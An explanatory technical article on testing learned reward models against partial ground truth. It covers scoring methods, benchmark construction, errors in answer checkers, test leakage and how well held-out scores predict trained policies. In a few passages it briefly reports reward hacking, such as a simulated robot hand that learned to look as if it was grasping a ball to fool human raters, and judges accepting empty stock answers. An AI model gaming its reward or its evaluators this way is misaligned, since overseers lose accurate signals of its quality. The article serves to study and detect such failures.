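# Checking a learned reward model against partial ground truth before relying on it

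## What a reward model is and what there is to check it against

A reward model is a learned program that gives a number to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers train one, usually from examples of human judgement, when they cannot write the scoring rule themselves. They then use its scores to choose between outputs or to train the system that produces them. The true reward is the objective that the reward model is meant to capture. A short program can compute it for a board game or a sum, but nobody can compute it for most of what people ask of a chatbot. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats the lack of a universally good reward function for chatbots as the reason this training method (RLHF) exists.

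This makes a reward model hard to test, because its scores can't be compared with the true reward on every task. If the true reward were available everywhere, there would be no need to train the model. Testers usually have partial ground truth, which is the true reward, or a stand-in they trust, on only some tasks or answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the common case as one where checkable answers are scarce but not absent. Testers can measure agreement on that small part, but it is harder to decide what the agreement implies for the tasks where they have no ground truth.

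### Policies, scores and optimization

A policy is the system whose behaviour the reward scores, or formally, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text, though it is often simpler to treat the whole answer as one action. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor once for every step before it. A robot that collects 0, 0 and then 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, has a return of 0.81. Regret is the true return lost by optimizing the reward model instead of the true reward. If the best possible policy has a true return of 10, and the policy that the reward model rates best has a true return of 7, the regret is 3.

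For language models the usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If answers *a* and *b* have scores $r_a$ and $r_b$, the probability that a judge prefers *a* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

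Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first answer, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so a single score means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) dealt with this by shifting every model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

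People commonly use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user keeps the first. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many times.

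KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A policy that used to give each of two answers half the time, and now always gives the first, has moved by log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from moving too far. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 nats for the best of 4 answers and about 6 for the best of 1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, which is only about 10 nats.

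### Where the truth comes from

A programmed reward in a simulator is the most complete kind of ground truth. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, used a simulated maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They knew the true reward because it was part of the program. They used it to generate training labels for four reward-learning methods and compared what each method learned with the original. With a programmed reward, a tester can get the true score of any movement with very little computation. But the reward covers only what its programmer could measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example that a simulator can compute an object's distance from the positions it stores, whereas cleanliness requires other evidence. A reward model could match such a reward perfectly and still fail to detect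 dirt. The labels in the maze experiment also came from a program, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the same methods handle human mistakes.

Outside simulators, programs can still check some answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists mathematics, code and retrieval among the tasks where this works, and notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. In *RLAnything* (2026), code counts as correct if it passes every test supplied with the problem. However, code can pass every supplied test and still fail on an untested input, and a correct final number can come from bad reasoning. These checks can also require manual work. For *RewardBench 2*, a set of test questions for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used small programs to check instructions such as answering without the letter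 u, then read each example to make sure that obeying the instruction had not spoiled the answer. For mathematics, they selected candidate answers by majority vote, then verified every item by hand because programs are unreliable at extracting the final answer from a text.

Where no program can judge, experts can label a sample, but it has to be small. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human labelling throughout a training run infeasible. The researchers relied on an automated judge and checked it against people at 24 randomly chosen points in training. Two of the paper's authors did the scoring with the judge's rubrics, and the average gap was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is decent support for using the judge to follow averages, but much weaker support for trusting any single score, because an average over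 24 points can hide a few large errors and the raters were not independent of the project.

Human labels are not the true reward either. *Lecture 8*, from the course that goes with Lambert's textbook, says that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular when the choices are complex, and have several dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. People can also be fooled, as when a simulated robot hand, recalled by Gao and colleagues, learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, objects that even recent evaluations often take their labels from rules of thumb or other AI models rather than from people. It warns that a reward model can look accurate on those labels while failing in the cases that matter.

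The remaining option is to use the scores of a stronger reward model, called a gold reward model, as the ground truth. Gao and colleagues did this because the measurements they wanted would have required far too many human labels. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could track the "true" reward however far they took the optimization. Testers also use weaker versions of this method. *RLAnything*, for example, labels a single step of a computer task by the majority vote of eight judgements from a larger model.

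Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model does not capture the gap between its own scores and people's judgments. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a small model can agree with the gold one for reasons unrelated to quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) has this problem. Its gold model was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories, and the models under test came from the same family, Qwen3. Some of their measured advantage may therefore reflect tendencies shared within that family. The paper proposes comparing the gold model with the model it was fine-tuned from, on the same pairs of answers, but concedes that agreement between the two would still not establish quality as humans see it.

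### Why watching the trained policy is not enough

A reward model can also be checked without comparing scores, by training a policy on it and looking at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, and they show that it can reject a good reward model or accept a bad one.

Suppose a robot can reach three states, A, B and C. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the reward model has learned the order A, C, B. A policy trained on it goes to A, as the user wanted, so the reward model passes. If A then becomes unreachable, perhaps because of a closed door, the policy goes to C, the user's least favourite. The reward model was wrong all along, but watching the policy revealed only which state it ranked first. The mistake would do no harm if A were always reachable, but a tester seldom knows that it will be. Partly for this reason, *Specifying Reward Functions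 for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how two reward functions rank a whole collection of behaviours. Training policies in the paper's environments would also have required substantial resources.

Something similar happened in the maze experiment. Two of the four learned rewards came from a method that trains a reward model and a policy together. The policies trained this way had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Anyone who checked only those policies would have approved both reward models, but when Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on the same two rewards, the true returns were −27.3 and −30.7.

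The opposite error is to blame a good reward model for a failed training run. Reinforcement learning may not find the behaviour that the reward favours. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the choice of algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure all make it harder to measure what a reward contributed. The starting policy matters too. Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages. Where the true reward is available, a simple control is to train a second policy on it. If that policy also fails, the training is probably at fault.

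For these reasons, the reward model needs its own test, although the trained policy is still informative. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) takes the same view for language models. Direct tests are also limited. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any method that treats the reward model as a black box is informative only about the situations it visited during testing.

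### Four claims that a check may support

When someone reports that a reward model works, they may mean different things. The most modest claim is that it ranks typical answers well, usually giving the better of two ordinary answers the higher score. A more demanding claim is that it can pick the best of many answers. A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), in which a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, shows how much these two claims can differ.

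| Answer | How often the policy gives it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

When two different answers are drawn at random, the reward model prefers the better one about 92% of the time, because answer 3 is rarely drawn. But best-of-n sampling picks answer 3 whenever it is among the candidates, which becomes more likely as n grows. Average true quality is 0.74 with one draw and rises to 0.84 with the best of 4, so the reward model is helping. With the best of 100, answer 3 is among the candidates 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.47. The numbers are invented, so they show only that this can happen, but a tester who had measured the 92% would have had no warning of the drop.

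Another claim is that the reward model can train a policy. Training changes the policy, whereas choosing among its answers does not. As Pan and colleagues put it, the reward model then has to extrapolate to text increasingly far from its training data. *Physical AI* makes the same point about robots: accuracy on existing records does not ensure reliability once optimization drives the policy into new states. The claim also depends on the training set-up, for the reasons above, so evidence for it is specific to the combination of reward model, policy and algorithm tested.

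The last claim is that the reward model does any of these things on tasks harder than the ones used to test it. This is usually the claim people rely on, and they have the least direct evidence for it because the tasks with known answers are often the easy ones.

The checks are best run roughly in order of effort, from least to most. Scoring the model on tasks with known answers requires no training run and can rule out a bad model, although the scores may not predict how a policy trained on it will behave. Where the true reward is known as a function, as in a simulator, a tester can also measure the distance between the two reward functions, for example with EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues designed for this purpose. The next check is to optimize deliberately against the reward model and find the point where its score keeps rising while the true reward falls. If the model passes these checks,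 the tester can hide the known answers to some hard tasks and see whether the model's success on easy tasks carries over to them. The tester can then use the results to decide how hard to optimize against the model in use and how often to check it again.

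## Building a test set from tasks with known answers and scoring on it

To test a reward model on tasks with known answers, the tester chooses the tasks, collects prompts that the model did not see in training, samples several answers to each prompt, establishes which answers are right, scores the reward model on them, and reports how uncertain the score is. The steps are the same in a simulator, except that recorded movements replace the answers and the programmed reward is the ground truth.

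Two public test sets for language models apply these steps differently. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 from 1,865 prompts, most of which come with one right answer and three wrong ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations, which contains 16,038 pairs of answers that people voted on, and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 answers a program can check.

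### Choosing tasks and collecting prompts

A useful task resembles the reward model's intended use and has answers that someone can verify. These requirements often conflict, but using different verification methods for different tasks can help. RewardBench 2, for example, uses a different method for each of its six domains.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | How the builders established the truth |
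|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break an added instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | Small programs, then reading by hand |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result | Majority vote, then checking by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that a chatbot should refuse | A language model with written criteria, then checking by hand |
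| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The way of producing the answers guarantees it |
| Ties | 102 | They fall outside a set of equally good answers | Checking by hand |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. The average can also hide a weakness that matters for a particular use. The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instruction following, compared with 98.4% on Focus.

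About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked a chatbot and agreed to share. Malik and colleagues sorted them by quality and topic with automatic classifiers, selected about 3,000, and narrowed those to the final set by hand. They also compared the prompts with twenty widely used evaluations of language models and found no overlap. These steps matter because a reward model may have trained on public prompts, in which case its score partly reflects memory. Also, if the tester later measures a trained chatbot on the same public prompts, good results on both tests are not independent evidence.

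Frick and colleagues, by contrast, drew their checkable prompts from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP Plus (short programs) and IFEval (following instructions). These come with ready-made checkers, and a tester can add any other benchmark that has one, but the prompts are public. The other half of the test set uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and choose the better one. This half covers 6,120 voters and more than 121 languages, and the builders can refresh it with new votes at any time.

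A tester who holds back part of a private data set has to split it by prompt. If a prompt has one pair of answers in the training set and another in the test set, the reward model has already learned something about that prompt.

### Sampling the answers

The choice of wrong answers largely determines how hard the test is. One shortcut is to tell a language model to make mistakes on purpose. Malik and colleagues tried this for Factuality and found that reward models detected the deliberate errors more easily than natural ones. A test that contains only deliberate errors will therefore probably overstate a reward model's accuracy. Malik and colleagues still kept some, because natural errors alone would have left too few prompts.

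Another choice is whether one system or several should write the answers. RewardBench 2 draws on 20 models, with good reason. In a side experiment on 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so taking all the answers from one family could give reward models from that family an unfair advantage or disadvantage. For precise instruction following, however, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a well-written answer that broke the instruction might be compared with a poor one that followed it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

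In the half of Preference Proxy Evaluations where answers can be checked, one model wrote all 32 answers to each prompt, and four different models were used across the test set. This is closer to how people use a reward model, because best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both compare answers from one policy. The answers resemble each other, and their errors occur naturally.

Frick and colleagues then discarded prompts where every answer was right or every answer was wrong, since no reward model can choose well or badly there. They also removed most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. They set the lower limit because a rare right answer to a multiple-choice question is often a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning. The filter makes the test more informative per prompt, but the scores then reflect performance on questions that were moderately hard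 for the four models that wrote the answers. Questions those models almost never solved are absent, so a tester who cares about hard tasks should record what the filter removed.

### Establishing which answers are right

For Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Malik and colleagues then assembled the groups of four and asked a second language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to find the most accurate answer in each. They dropped the prompts on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. This improves the labels but probably also removes many of the difficult cases. The second check also catches fewer errors than it may seem to, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as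 much information as two independent votes.

Focus requires no labelling. A language model rewrites the prompt to ask for something slightly different, for example the effects of the 1945 atomic bombings instead of the arguments for and against them. An answer to the rewritten prompt is off-topic for the original. Malik and colleagues checked that the method works but did not check every item.

Safety is difficult for a different reason: people disagree about what a chatbot should refuse. Malik and colleagues left out several contested categories, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the chatbot as a person. This makes the labels more defensible, but a high Safety score is therefore no evidence about the contested cases.

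In one half of Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark's own program checks whether each of the 32 answers is right by running tests on code or matching the final answer. The other half uses visitors' votes as the ground truth. Frick and colleagues avoided using language models as judges to keep the models' biases out of the labels.

### What the scores measure

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. Frick and colleagues compute it on the votes, excluding ties, and on five pairs of one right and one wrong answer for each checkable prompt.

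One-in-four accuracy, the main score in RewardBench 2, requires the right answer to outscore all three wrong ones. Guessing gives 25%, compared with 50% on single comparisons, which leaves more room between a weak reward model and a strong one. One-in-four accuracy is also stricter than pairwise accuracy, the share of single comparisons the model wins. A reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy beats all three wrong answers 73% of the time (0.9³) if its errors are independent, 90% if they always fall on the same prompts, and 70% if they never fall on the same prompt. Converting one accuracy into the other therefore requires the individual results.

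Rank correlation within a prompt applies when the ground truth has more than two levels, as with a programmed reward or human ratings. Kendall's tau is the number of answer pairs the reward model orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers form six pairs, so one wrongly ordered pair gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score is the same whether the model swaps the two best answers or the two worst, but only swapping the two best changes which answer the user gets.

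The correlations in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* measure whether a reward model ranks 20 chatbots in the same order as the voters do. A reward model can do this well and still often disagree with individual votes. On the benchmark's web page, Frick, Li and colleagues list results for hard prompts in which Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, the lowest figure in the table, but had a rank correlation across chatbots of 0.95, close to the highest. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels many individual errors, but someone who uses the reward model to choose between two answers doesn't benefit from that averaging.

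Best-of-k correctness applies best-of-n sampling to the stored answers by measuring how often the highest-scoring of k randomly drawn answers is right. Frick and colleagues do this for every k from 1 to 32. They report the curve's highest point, its end point, and its average squared distance from the curve of an ideal reward model, which would select a right answer whenever one was drawn. If the end point is lower than the highest point, the reward model has begun to select worse answers as k grows. This happened to many reward models on the programming tasks. But the best of 32 is a fairly mild test, because it corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats.

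Two reward models with the same accuracy can differ on this score. In the following invented example, a policy gave six answers to one prompt, three right and three wrong, and both models scored them.

| Answer | Correct | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | No | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | No | 0.5 | 0.3 |
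| 6 | No | 0.4 | 0.2 |

There are nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and each model orders six of them correctly, for an accuracy of 67%. Model A's mistakes all come from underrating answer 3, and Model B's all come from ranking answer 4 first. When two answers are drawn at random, both models return a right one 60% of the time. These rates are equal because choosing the better of two answers takes a single comparison, and the models have the same pairwise accuracy. Model A's rate rises to 80% with three answers and 100% with all six, while Model B's falls to 50% and then to 0%.

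Real reward models differ in the same way, though by less. In the published tables, InternLM2-20B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B both have a pairwise accuracy of 0.70 on MATH, but their best-of-k scores are 0.538 and 0.500. These figures are based on roughly 500 prompts, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

Frick and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve. They rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, and the area is then the probability that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. For a single prompt, it equals pairwise accuracy over all the pairs, so it would be 0.67 for both models in the example. Over many prompts, it also depends on whether a given rescaled score means the same thing across prompts.

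A reward model is calibrated if the size of its score differences correctly predicts how often judges prefer the higher-scoring answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they should prefer it in about 73% of the pairs whose scores differ by 1. The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that judges prefer an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. A 73% prediction therefore has a squared error of 0.07 if judges prefer that answer and 0.53 if they don't. Doubling every score would leave accuracy and best-of-k results unchanged but raise the 73% prediction to 88%. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward is weighed against the KL penalty.

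The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 tests how a reward model scores answers to questions with several right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a reward model should not score red far above green. One part of the domain score requires every right answer to score above every wrong one. The other part requires the gap between right and wrong answers to be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Scores of 5.0 for red, 4.6 for green and 2.0 for brown would satisfy both. If green scored 2.5 instead, the scores would satisfy only the first, and a policy trained on them would gain more reward by switching from green to red than from brown to green.

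None of these scores is best for every purpose, and how well each predicts the result of training is a separate empirical question. A tester who plans to use best-of-n sampling should at least measure best-of-k correctness, with k as large as n.

### How large the sampling error is

A test set is a sample of the prompts that the tester might have used, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

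$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Math domain has 183 questions. A reward model that gets 70% of them right has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 183), or 6.6 percentage points, so its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be from 63% to 77%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of 2 points would take about 2,000. Many published scores differ by less than 6.6 points. For example, two Skywork reward models scored 77.6% and 77.0% on Math, a difference of one question.

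Comparing two reward models on the same items measures the difference between them more precisely than scoring each on a separate set, because the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose that only A is right on 20 of the 183 items and only B is right on 10. A leads by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 5.8 points, so the lead could still be due to chance. The margin would be over 9 points if each model had answered a separate set of items.

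The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a model makes no errors on 573 items, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives an error rate between 0 and 0.7% for the same result. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, reports this interval for every error rate in an audit of answer checkers, including an observed rate of zero.

The items also have to be independent. Preference Proxy Evaluations has 12,775 pairs, five from each of 2,555 prompts, but a reward model that misinterprets a prompt will tend to get several of that prompt's pairs wrong. Treating the pairs as independent therefore makes the margin of error too small. A simple remedy is to resample the prompts at random many times, keeping each prompt's pairs together, then compute the score on each resample and report the spread.

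Picking the best of several reward models adds an error that the margin does not include. If 20 reward models all had a true accuracy of 70% on the Math questions, and their errors were independent, the best would be expected to score about 76% by luck. A tester who picks the best of many candidates should score it again on fresh items before quoting its accuracy.

### When the checker or the label is wrong

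More items reduce sampling error, but they do not correct wrong labels. The most common way to label answers automatically is with a program that compares the final answer with a reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs of this type on answers to mathematics problems. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct, after finding that it agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct. But the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder data sets, usually because the answer had an unexpected form. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger language models. This is a problem for testing a reward model, because the labels are least reliable on hard questions and good answers.

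The share of a checker's rejections that are mistaken can be much larger than the share of right answers it rejects. If 70 of 100 answers are right, and the checker rejects 14% of those 70 along with all 30 wrong answers, then about 10 of its 40 rejections, or a quarter, are mistaken. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers one checker had rejected on a large mathematics data set were correct.

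These mistakes limit the score a reward model can reach. If a quarter of the supposedly wrong answers are right, a quarter of the test pairs contain two right answers, and even a perfect reward model would match the checker on only about half of those pairs. It would score about 88% overall, or 81% at the rate in *TinyV*. The checker's mistakes can also raise the score. If the checker rejects correct answers with unusual formatting and the reward model gives the same formatting low scores, their shared mistake counts as agreement.

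Xin measured such errors without human labels by rewriting reference answers in equivalent forms and running the checker on them, so that any rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of the same program library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Most of the default setting's failures came from trivial changes, such as a full stop or a line break after the answer. Real answers contain these variations at different rates, so the figures do not predict how many labels in a given test set are wrong. Because results vary with the checker and its settings, a tester should record exactly which ones produced the labels.

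Changing a correct answer so that it becomes wrong tests whether a checker accepts wrong answers. One of Xin's four checkers allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. Its overall error rate of 16% did not reveal this threshold, so an audit should report errors by type of answer.

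Unit tests for code mostly err by accepting incorrect programs. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 15.3% of a language model's programs passed the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but failed a larger set of tests. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the larger set had rejected some correct ones. Reference answers can also contain errors. The survey reports faulty references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

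Language models used as checkers are more flexible than rule-based programs about the form of an answer, but easier to fool. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while a rule-based program accepted none. In another study, language models judged responses consisting only of a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase such as "Thought Process:". Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Ordinary sampled answers seldom look like this, so the weakness may do little harm in a fixed test set, but it becomes serious when the answers come from a policy trained against a similar judge.

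A sensible compromise is to run the program first and send only the answers it rejects to a language model. Huang and colleagues found that this recovered about 3 percentage points of the right answers, while more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. Developers also choose the type of checker by subject. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and model-based ones for science and mathematics.

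Auditing a sample of decisions is worthwhile for any checker. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited a checker of scientific computing tasks and found 9 errors in 1,200 cases. The checker had accepted three wrong outputs and rejected six right ones, all of which described the same surface with a different mesh. A smaller audit can rule out large error rates but not small ones. If a tester reads 100 decisions and finds no mistakes, the Wilson interval still includes error rates of up to 3.7%.

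Human votes raise a different problem, because two people may disagree without either being mistaken. If 80% of people would prefer one answer in each pair, a reward model that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a single random voter only 80% of the time. Preference Proxy Evaluations has one vote per comparison, which makes it impossible to separate the reward model's errors from disagreement among voters. On the hard prompts, the best result in the published table was 68.6%, from a group of language models judging together. Their true error rate is lower than 31%, but the single votes can't show how much lower. Collecting several votes on even a few hundred pairs would give an estimate of the highest agreement a reward model could reach.

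Votes may also reflect style. Frick and colleagues included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, that favours longer answers. On the hard prompts it agreed with 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than the 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On the checkable pairs the baseline scored 46%, worse than guessing, and Nemotron scored 61%. The votes are not necessarily mistaken, since longer answers to hard questions may sometimes be better. But a crude baseline takes minutes to run, and a reward model that cannot beat it has not been shown to measure quality.

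### Leaked test prompts

A reward model may also score well because it, or the language model it was built on, has seen the test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers gave language models the first 60% of each problem in a 500-problem subset of MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B 3.8% of the time. A reward model built on the Qwen model might therefore recognize right answers to MATH questions that it could not judge if it had never seen them. Frick and colleagues, whose checkable prompts include MATH, acknowledge that leakage is a real possibility.

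The most direct way to check whether a reward model was trained on the test prompts is to search its training data, but developers often do not publish that data. Malik and colleagues compared the prompts with twenty other evaluations, but this cannot rule out the problem, since a prompt can be absent from all twenty and still be in a reward model's training set.

*CleanScore* (2026) tests for leakage without access to the training data. It rewords public questions, keeping the problem and answer the same, and compares a model's accuracy on the two versions. A large drop suggests that the model memorized the original. The reworded questions must be no harder than the originals, so *CleanScore* also checks for questions that more than one model failed only after the rewording. With 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the margins were between 3.5 and 5.8 percentage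 points, so the test would miss a small amount of leakage.

For a reward model, the tester can rewrite the prompts, sample new answers, and compare pairwise accuracy on the old and new versions. Keeping some prompts private from the start is also prudent, because a published test set can enter the training data of later models.

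## How well held-out scores predict the policy that training produces

Held-out scores measure how well a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, but a developer usually wants to know how good a policy will be after optimization against that reward model. To study the link, researchers score several reward models on a test set, optimize a separate policy against each one, and measure how good each policy is. They then correlate the test scores with the policies' results. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of results follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and a Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings agree. Both run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no correlation.

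Best-of-n sampling takes little compute to study because the same stored answers can be reused for any number of reward models. Reinforcement learning needs a new training run for each. Malik and colleagues, for example, tested best-of-n sampling with 113 reward models but reinforcement learning with only 17.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They optimized two policies against each reward model, one by taking the best of 1,280 answers and the other by PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) with no KL penalty. Each reward model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings.

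The result for each combination is the share of the attainable improvement that the policy achieved. If the starting policy has an average gold score of 2, a policy optimized on the gold model reaches 6, and a policy optimized on the imperfect model reaches 5, the result is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75. This ratio is the paper's measure of regret, although a higher value is better.

The Spearman correlation between this ratio and accuracy on the first version of RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. Wen and colleagues also checked how well a developer would do by choosing the most accurate reward model. They took the reciprocal of the resulting policy's rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third) and averaged it over the gold models, so a policy that always came second would score 0.5.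 The average was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO.

Using five answers per prompt in the test set instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the variation between randomly drawn test sets. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers on fewer prompts generally worked better than the reverse, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. For a fixed number of human comparisons, extra answers helped for best-of-n sampling but made no clear difference for PPO.

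The correlation also depended on the test prompts. When GPT-4o reworded some of them without changing their meaning, the correlation for best-of-n sampling hardly changed, but the one for PPO fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew. Under best-of-n sampling, results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other subject. Under PPO, the correlation was only 0.15 even for the matching subject, possibly because training on one kind of prompt affects the answers to others.

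Calibration error had almost no relation to the results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is weak evidence against calibration as a test, because calibration should matter most with a KL penalty, and these runs had none. In a further experiment with the same reward models, adding a penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation between accuracy and the PPO results from 0.48 to 0.67, although choosing the most accurate model became less reliable. The main experiment, also without a penalty, gave 0.61 rather than 0.48, and the paper does not explain the difference. If it comes from repeating the training runs, chance alone can move the correlation by more than 0.1.

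The design's advantage is that every answer has a gold score. But random label flips are a mild kind of error because they do not favour any particular style or topic, whereas real reward models often have systematic faults, such as a preference for long answers. A side experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the way reward models differ affects how well accuracy predicts best-of-n results. Accuracy was a much worse predictor when the models differed in the amount of training data than when they differed only in their base language model.

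### Selection and training in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling by generating 16 answers per prompt with one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven evaluations that include mathematics, code and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The Pearson correlation between the models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of the answers they selected was 0.87. If the 113 models were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.82 to 0.91, but many are variants that the researchers trained from the same data. The correlation also comes from a policy with room to improve. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies but rejected them because more of the 16 answers were correct, so the choice among them made less difference.

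They then trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations.

| Reward models | Runs | Score on RewardBench 2 | Result of best-of-16 | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and prompts as the policy's training | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
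| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

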